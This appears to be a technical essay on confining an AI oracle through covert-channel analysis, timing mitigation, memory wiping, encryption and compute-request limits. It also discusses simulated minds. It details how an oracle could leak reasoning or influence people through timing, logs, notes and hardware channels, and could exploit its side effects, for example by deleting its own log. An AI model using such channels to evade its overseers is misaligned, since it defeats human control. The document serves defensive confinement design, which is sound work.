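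An agent must know about its side effects to limit them on purpose, but the same knowledge lets it exploit them. This conflict is the main difficulty with asking an agent to govern the effects of its own thinking. Wentworth warns that his principles are for human designers, and that some would be dangerous as targets for the system itself. For example, "leave no trace" is a reasonable aim for somebody designing a server, but it gives the oracle a reason to delete its log.

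Others doubt that a list of written definitions is the right tool. A reply to Arbital's article on low impact argues that the concept probably has no clean theoretical definition, and that an AI should learn from people which changes are important. *0. CAST* treats low impact, obedience and willingness to shut down as consequences of one simple property, which developers could train for instead of a long list. Either approach might teach a system not to take other people's chips, but someone would still have to decide how many seconds and joules it may use, since those limits depend on what else the data centre has to do.

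### Minds inside the computation

Two runs of the oracle could look the same from outside, like the two programs in *Functional Side Effects* that both output 0, and differ only in what happens to a simulated person. To predict whether the operator will restart the pump, the first run builds a model of her so detailed that it can suffer, then deletes the model before printing "yes". The second run gets the same answer from a table of statistics, then pads its length and energy use to match the first. If the model suffered, only the first run did serious harm, but neither the information test nor the size test can distinguish the two runs.

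Nick Bostrom calls harm of this kind mindcrime. Yudkowsky argues that it could happen without malice, because the model that best predicts a person may be detailed enough to be a person. He notes that an AI might also model many possible versions of each human being. He allows that an efficient AI may avoid simulating complete people, but thinks even a partial model might contain enough of a person to be conscious.

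A check on outputs fails here because any suffering would occur while the program runs, and the number of runs can change without changing the output. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, other things being equal. On that view, a server that saved the first answer and sent it again, instead of running the program a second time, would give users the same output with half the suffering. Bostrom and Shulman, who present all their propositions tentatively, also suggest that regulation may need to cover harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought.

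Not everybody thinks a simulation can have moral standing. The philosopher John Searle, whose views Bostrom and Shulman reject, held that a program can't produce a mind merely by manipulating symbols, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. If he was right, the detailed model of the operator has no more moral standing than a table of statistics, though it takes more computation. Aguirre's *A Simulacrum of Revenge* raises doubts with a parable about a djinn who wants a human to suffer over and over. If the computer calculates only some of the simulated person's moments, it is unclear whether anyone suffers in the ones it leaves out.

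A commenter on *Computation hazards* couldn't imagine a brute-force search through most possible programs reaching anything sentient, even with a computer the size of the solar system. That may be right about brute-force search, but it doesn't apply to an AI that deliberately models people to predict them.

Tomasik argues in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) that sentience comes in degrees. If it had appeared all at once in evolution, two completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, even though children differ very little from their parents. He concludes that even the simple learning programs of his day deserved a very small but nonzero amount of moral concern. If he is right, the number of runs matters as well as the detail of each model, because a very small concern for each run may add up over billions of runs.

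Yudkowsky has proposed a nonperson predicate, a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for a given program. It may return "don't know" for many harmless programs, as long as it never clears a program that is a person. Such a test is hard to write. It can't even clear every simulation of gravity, since a large enough system of moving bodies could in principle encode a computer that runs a person. Asking a powerful AI to solve the problem might cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, because the AI might simulate people to find out what they would say about personhood.

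His list of corrigibility principles is more cautious. Under it, the AI should have no conscious experience of its own, for moral rather than safety reasons, and should not model other minds in accurate detail. It is unknown whether a very capable system could meet the first condition. The second hardly limits the pump oracle, which can judge whether a pump is safe without imagining the operator. It would limit a system built to predict people much more, and the case for applying it there depends on how likely one thinks it is that Searle was wrong.

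The system itself may also deserve protection. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that developers should avoid both creating dangerous AI systems and mistreating systems that merit moral concern. Erasing all of an oracle's memory after each answer is a sensible precaution if the oracle is merely a tool, but it would need more justification if the oracle had interests.

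### A graded list

For the yes/no oracle and systems like it, these considerations suggest four grades of treatment:

- Forbid private notes that later runs can read, changes to logs or to the system's own hardware, and any use of compute that nobody granted. The task can do without all of these, and they can carry a great deal of information or grow without limit. As a precaution, also forbid detailed simulation of people, even though it need not have any distinctive outside effect.
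- Limit running time, energy, working memory and the delay to other users. Every run needs some of each, so the limits should be in seconds, joules and bytes, with a steepening charge on compute where the system can weigh costs against accuracy.
- Route requests for more compute through the output channel, along with any notes that later runs really need. Somebody can then read and refuse them, and their bits count towards the same allowance as the answer. The arrival time belongs here too, unless every answer appears at the same moment.
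- Ignore the effect of one run on distant weather, the paths of individual air molecules, and the wear and heat from a run that stays within its limits. Radio noise belongs here only if nobody can get a receiver close enough to read it.

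## Which effects of thinking can a boundary govern?

After designers have sorted the oracle's effects into those to forbid, limit, route through the output or ignore, they still have to find out what they can enforce. An engineer can delete a notes file, for example, but can't stop time from passing while a chip computes for 40 seconds. Computer security researchers have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, because people often have to run programs they don't trust on data they want to keep private.

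### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem that arises when a customer runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves no evidence that something is wrong.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the program can write and another program can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels exist for another purpose but can carry extra information, like the bill for the program's services, which its owner has to see. Covert channels, such as the program's effect on how fast the machine runs for everybody else, were never meant to carry information.

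The oracle has all three kinds of channel. Its notes file is a storage channel, a request for another chip is a legitimate channel much like a bill, and a 40-second wait is a covert channel. Lampson's program leaks a customer's data to an accomplice, whereas the oracle may reveal its own reasoning to people who have no arrangement with it. The same defences apply to both because they restrict what a program can change outside itself, regardless of why it makes the change.

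The simplest defence is total isolation, where a confined program never calls another program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even reading a file involves the supervisor, the software that allocates the machine's resources. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. For a coding agent, this rule applies to every compiler, test or web tool it uses. The pump oracle calls almost no other programs, so it is much easier to confine.

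For bills and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking. The customer decides in advance what the program will put into these channels, and the supervisor enforces the decision, if necessary by slowing the program down or making unnecessary disk reads. Lampson warned that this could be inefficient, and said a customer who can accept some leakage might prefer to limit how much the channels can carry. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise Steven Lipner's 1975 reply as saying that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

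### Noninterference and its measured form

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the aim an exact form, noninterference, in 1982. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, describes the idea as relatively simple: nothing that one part of a system does can influence what another part later sees. Let $\ell$ be what an outsider puts into the system, $h$ what happens in the protected part, and "view" everything that the outsider can observe. Noninterference requires

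$$\text{view}(\ell, h) = \text{view}(\ell, h')$$

for every $\ell$ and every pair $h$ and $h'$.

No useful oracle can satisfy this, because its answer has to depend on its thinking. Designers therefore have to exempt the answer and ask how much everything else reveals. If $R$ is the system's reasoning, $Y$ its output and $E$ its other outside effects, they can require

$$I(R;E \mid Y) = H(E \mid Y) - H(E \mid R, Y) < b$$

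where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and an event that is sure to happen has none. $H(E \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about the outside effects for somebody who knows the answer. $H(E \mid R,Y)$ is what would remain if that person also knew the reasoning. The difference is the information that the effects give about the reasoning, and $b$ is the most that the designers will accept.

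Suppose that half of the oracle's questions are easy and take it 2 seconds, the other half are hard and take it 40 seconds, and its answer doesn't indicate which kind a question was. Somebody who knows only the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the wait, and somebody who also knows the reasoning has none, so the wait reveals 1 bit about the reasoning. If a faulty cable caused the long waits at random instead, knowing the reasoning wouldn't help predict them. Both people would have 1 bit of uncertainty, and the wait would reveal nothing about the reasoning.

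The measure is an average, which can hide rare but serious leaks. A system that writes a 1,000-bit note on one question in a thousand, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks only about 1 bit per question on average. A safer measure is the number of effects an observer could ever tell apart. If there are $N$ of them, no run can reveal more than $\log_2 N$ bits.

Neither version limits the size of an effect. A system that used a thousand chips in exactly the same way on every run would pass, because $E$ would never vary and $H(E \mid Y)$ would be zero. Designers therefore need separate limits on size.

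### Fixed budgets

The easiest way to enforce such limits is a budget. If a timer outside the system's control stops each run at 60 seconds and a power limit holds the chip to 700 watts, no run can use more than 42,000 joules. However, some runs on hard questions will stop before they reach a good answer. The designers also need to limit the number of runs, since a thousand runs a day could use 42 million joules, or nearly 12 kilowatt-hours.

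A budget limits information much less than it limits energy, because the system can still stop at any point below the limit. With a 60-second limit and a clock accurate to a hundredth of a second, the timing and content of an answer could carry 13.5 bits. With a 10-second limit, the answer can be either of two words at any of 900 moments, which gives 1,800 distinguishable messages, or 10.8 bits. Cutting the energy limit by five-sixths removes only 2.7 bits.

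### Release at set times

Designers can further reduce timing information by restricting when an answer may appear. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, put a timing mitigator between a system and its users. The mitigator delays outputs to limit how much information their timing reveals. Designers can choose any limit, but a stricter one makes the service slower.

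The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) explains that it holds an early output until the predicted time. If an output is late, the mitigator switches to a longer prediction, which reveals some information. A scheme in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* uses powers of two as its predictions. Lengthening the predictions for every type of request after one fails keeps the leakage low but can make the whole system slow.

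For the yes/no oracle, suppose that answers may appear only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 seconds after the question. An answer that is ready after 33 seconds then appears at 64. The seven times can carry at most

$$\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$$

bits, compared with 12.5 bits before. No answer takes more than twice as long to appear as it took to compute. If computing times are spread evenly between 1 and 60 seconds, the average answer is ready after 30.5 seconds and appears after 41.9. In that case the release times reveal about 1.9 bits on average, because more than two-thirds of the answers come at 32 or 64 seconds. The 2.8 bits are the most that a system could convey by choosing its release times.

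A single release time removes the timing information, but the operator must then wait as long for every answer as for the slowest one. If someone may be reading a power meter, the chip must also keep working for the whole period. A missing answer is still a third possible signal, along with "yes" and "no". Designers could remove it by having the release program print a random word whenever the oracle fails, but an operator who relies on these answers to restart pumps would probably prefer no answer to a random one.

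| Rule for the yes/no oracle | Messages an observer could tell apart | Most bits, including the answer | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hundredth of a second from 1 to 60 seconds | 11,800 | 13.5 | 30.5 seconds |
| Seven release times, always an answer | 14 | 3.8 | 41.9 seconds |
| Seven release times, or a blank | 15 | 3.9 | 41.9 seconds if an answer comes |
| One release time at 60 seconds, or a blank | 3 | 1.6 | 60 seconds |

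Doubling isn't necessarily the best schedule. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) treats choosing a schedule as an optimisation problem. Designers set a limit on delay, then merge groups of running times to keep an observer as uncertain as possible. Finding the best fixed way to merge them is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. For seven release times, a computer could try every possibility.

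Adding a random delay to each answer makes each observation less informative, but an observer can compensate by averaging many observations. Lampson noted that a program can send information reliably through a noisy channel if it has any effect on the channel at all, though perhaps very slowly. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* adds that random delays protect only particular kinds of workload. With set release times, the limit holds for every answer.

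### Erasing memory between runs

Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program have no memory, so that it can't save information from one call to the next. For the oracle, this means starting every run from the same saved copy of the system, and wiping working memory, temporary files and caches afterwards. A question about the pump on Monday then can't change the answer to a question about the valve on Tuesday through anything left on the machine.

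Wiping an oracle's memory takes little time, but the next run has to recompute anything it could have reused from the last one. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier studies in which reusing stored results for the opening of a prompt shortened the wait for a reply by up to 73 per cent. An oracle that forgets everything also can't learn from its mistakes unless somebody retrains it, and retraining it on old logs gives it a memory again.

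Erasing a machine's memory between runs doesn't erase the effects of its earlier answers on the world. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes imagines that his oracle finds a cure for cancer and can still read the internet afterwards, when the newspapers are full of stories about it. If someone then asks for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the oracle may predict that the cure will come from the famous oracle in Mexico, and so has to predict what that oracle would say. Byrnes would ask instead for a cure found by a group without access to any AI oracle. On a smaller scale, an operator may mention Monday's answer in Tuesday's question. To keep earlier answers from reaching later runs, the operators would have to control what each new run reads, which gets harder the more recent its information has to be.

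### Repeatable execution

A repeatable run goes through the same steps and gives the same result whenever it starts from the same input. If engineers repeat the run on another machine and get a different result, something other than the declared input has affected one of the runs.

Ordinary AI hardware often isn't repeatable in this sense. Byrnes mentions race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Through them, information about the physical machine can get into the system's model of the world. A commenter on his post pointed out that GPUs aren't deterministic. One reason is that computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right and rounds each time, but to 1,010 if it adds the two fours first. A GPU does thousands of additions at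 once, and their order can change from run to run. Engineers can keep the order the same, but this usually slows the computation.

They also have to keep the system away from clocks, temperature sensors and anything else that varies between runs. This brings the run closer to Byrnes's sealed bunker, because a system that can't observe the time has less chance of learning how its delays affect people. But it controls only what reaches the system. If a repeatable oracle takes 40 seconds to answer a hard question, it takes 40 seconds every time, and the operator still sees the delay.

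Lipner considered a related remedy, in which each program sees a virtual time that depends only on its own activities. According to the Purdue slides, this seemed to solve the covert channel problem, but it was unclear whether it was possible, because users can also tell time from outside the system. Similarly, an operator could still time an oracle with a wristwatch even if the oracle had only a virtual clock.

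### Separate hardware and shared machines

If the oracle has a machine to itself, no other program can detect what it does to the processor's caches, the memory or the queue. Designers lose the savings from sharing, which server measurements by Luo and colleagues suggest may be large. A dedicated machine still has a power cable and a network cable, and people can still see how long it takes. Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* lists power consumption and system load among the covert channels.

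Most systems share hardware, and timing is the hardest thing to protect when they do. A processor keeps recently used data in small, fast caches, so what one program leaves there can make the next program faster or slower. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) argued that operating systems should guard against this as systematically as they stop one program from reading another's memory. They built this protection into seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved that it keeps programs' storage separate.

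*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that those proofs don't cover timing because they have no concept of time. It claims that a proof for timing is possible, but only for hardware that keeps to an agreed contract. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) took a step towards such a proof by putting time protection into a form that engineers could connect to the existing proofs. It also reports that in earlier tests the hardware lacked the mechanisms to close the channels completely, even when the operating system did nothing except keep programs apart. Before this work, Cock, Ge and colleagues had to rely on measurement, collecting 2,000 hours of observations on two timing channels. Such measurements can show that a defence reduces a known leak, but not that no leak remains.

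AI services have a similar problem when they share stored results between users. A reply begins sooner if the server has already processed the opening of the prompt, so one user can learn something about another's prompt from the delay before the first token. Giving each user a separate cache prevents this. In Yan and Zhang's tests, separate caches raised the median delay for ordinary users by about 45 per cent on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several-fold on smaller models as the load increased.

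Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, leaves the cache shared. It counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. When the count passes a limit, Mirage delays the whole reply so that it looks as if the server had started from scratch, and the chip does other work during the delay. Across three families of models, Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of random guessing. The server also handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as with separate caches.

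These results are good against users who might spy on each other, but they apply only partly to an oracle. Mirage depends on an outsider needing many guesses, and it cannot detect a model that varies its own running time. It also doesn't hide the length of a reply or the first few queries after a sensitive opening, or prevent leaks through the hardware.

A simpler defence is to send tokens in batches instead of one at a time, so that the network traffic reveals less about each token's size and timing. *Whisper Leak* (2025) found in simulations that this was highly effective for most of the commercial models it examined, though GPT-4o mini benefited much less for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Batching makes the text reach the user in bursts. Some providers already batch tokens, probably to reduce network traffic or make the display smoother.

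Efficiency measures often create these leaks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) discusses speculative decoding, in which a service drafts several tokens using little computation and keeps the ones the main model accepts. The number it keeps depends on the text, so the pattern of network traffic does too. A service that always did the same amount of work for each token wouldn't have this leak, but it would be slower.

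### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the question and keeps the key. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without being able to read them, and the user decrypts the result. The server can multiply an encrypted number only so many times before having to refresh it with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

A server that can't read the data it processes can't take a shortcut when a question is easy. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) built a system that generates text on the server while the user stays offline. The model's dimensions, the data layout, the prompt length and the number of tokens to generate fix the whole sequence of operations before the run begins. If these are the same, an easy question takes as many steps as a hard one. A release schedule is meant to imitate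 this uniformity from outside.

Encryption greatly increases the time and energy the model needs. With Kanpak and Unat's improvements, the system took 4,630 seconds on one H100 to process a prompt for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and 544 seconds for each token after the first. Without the improvements, a token took 4,715 seconds. These figures come without a time for the unencrypted model, but a service that writes 50 tokens a second would be about 27,000 times as fast as the improved version. If the chip drew its full 700 watts, each token would use about 381,000 joules, as much energy as 440 median Gemini prompts.

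Newer models can run under encryption as well. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, which is about 4,800 times as slow as 50 tokens a second. Kanpak and Unat point out that Cachemir doesn't choose the next token under encryption, so it can't generate text without outside help. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues ran a 128-token input through the same model once in 366.4 seconds, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware.

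Encryption can also change the answer, because it replaces some of the model's calculations with approximations. Kanpak and Unat compared a small encrypted model with the ordinary version on prompts of 40 to 52 tokens, and the first output token differed at one of the thirteen lengths. If an oracle answers with a single word, one such error could change its whole answer.

Encryption still leaves some information unprotected. Fan and colleagues treat the running time and input length as public, and neither team tries to defend against physical side channels. Whoever holds the key can still read the whole output. Encryption also hides the reasoning from anyone without the key, including people who might want to check it for deception. For the pump oracle, it would make sense to give the operators the key, so that the people responsible for the system can read the reasoning but data-centre staff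 and other users cannot.

### Requests for more compute

Lampson's treatment of the bill is a good model for handling requests for compute. He thought restricting a bill's format could reduce the information in it to "a few bits or tens of bits". An oracle that can request more chips in free text has a second output channel, which it could use to persuade people. Designers can replace the free text with a form that has only a few options.

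Suppose that the oracle can make a request at three set points in a run, after 15, 30 and 45 seconds. Each time, it may ask for one of four amounts or for nothing, so it has five options. Three chances give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible patterns, and

$$\log_2 125 \approx 6.97$$

so the requests carry at most 7 bits. The points have to be fixed, because otherwise the moment of each request would carry information too.

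Seven bits already exceeds the five-bit allowance used earlier for the oracle's answers. With a single release time, the oracle's answer or blank has three possibilities, which brings the total for three requests to 375 patterns, or about 8.6 bits. With one request there are 15 patterns, or 3.9 bits, which is within the allowance.

The fixed form limits how much information a request can contain, but not how much hardware the oracle can request, since one of the four amounts could be a thousand chips. A person therefore has to decide whether to grant each request, and she can consider who else needs the hardware without the oracle having to know. A 60-second run may have to pause for several minutes while she decides. Her decision also gives the oracle information. If she refuses whenever the data centre is busy, each refusal is evidence about conditions outside.

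Lampson's masking avoids both problems. He compares it to a purchase order, where the customer works out the bill in advance from the supplier's published terms. The operator would look at the question, choose an amount of compute and start the run, and the oracle would have no way to ask for more. The oracle then conveys nothing through how much compute it uses, provided that the chip keeps working until the full amount is used. The operator will sometimes allot too much compute to an easy question and too little to a hard one, and she can't use anything the oracle has learned about the question's difficulty.

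### Few bits can have large effects

A limit in bits restricts how many messages an observer can tell apart, but it doesn't limit what she does in response. The effect of a message depends mainly on what the person receiving it is ready to do. A fire alarm conveys one bit and can empty a building. In the pump example, changing a quick "no" to a quick "yes" raises the chance of a restart from 0.1 to 0.9, though one bit is enough to distinguish the two answers.

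This is why no single value of $b$ is safe for every use of an oracle. If the question is whether to evacuate a city, a one-bit answer can do great harm. The condition on $I(R;E \mid Y)$ also leaves out the effect of the answer itself, which normally accounts for most of an oracle's influence. Scheduling and wiping can stop the system from adding to that influence by other routes, but they can't prevent the harm caused by a wrong answer.

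Small amounts of information also add up. At 2.8 bits each, a thousand answers can carry 2,800 bits through their release times, enough for about 350 characters of plain text. Designers can cap the total per day or per observer and have the oracle stop answering when it reaches the cap. They can also limit what people do with an answer. For example, a rule that nobody restarts a pump without checking a pressure gauge reduces the influence of both the oracle's answer and its timing, even if the designers have miscounted the bits.

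### What no known measure removes

Designers can keep heat and delay from revealing information about a computation, but no known measure eliminates them. Ordinary hardware always gives off some heat and wears out, and other jobs cannot use the time that one job spends on a chip. Some of the defences increase these effects. A chip that finds its answer in two seconds but keeps working for sixty, to hide when it finished, releases thirty times as much heat as it needs to. Encryption multiplies the time for a single token by thousands.

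Designers also cannot make failure impossible, so an observer may always see something other than a permitted answer. They can decide what a failure looks like from outside, but only if the part that releases the answers keeps working. Wiping the system between runs cannot erase what people remember, such as an answer an operator has read or a delay she has noticed.

On shared machines, the operating system cannot remove some timing differences because the hardware provides no way to do so. Moving the oracle to a separate machine can avoid this problem, but designers still need a complete list of the ways the oracle affects its surroundings. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever have a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

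New channels also appear as hardware changes. Manufacturers have added protections to memory chips against Rowhammer, a fault in which reading one row of cells flips bits in another. *Understanding and Mitigating Covert Channel and Side Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that these protections create a timing channel, because the chip pauses to refresh the cells at risk. In the simulated system, such a refresh takes at least 192 billionths of a second, but the channel closed only when the pause was shorter than 10 billionths of a second. Engineers who listed channels before these protections existed could not have included this one.
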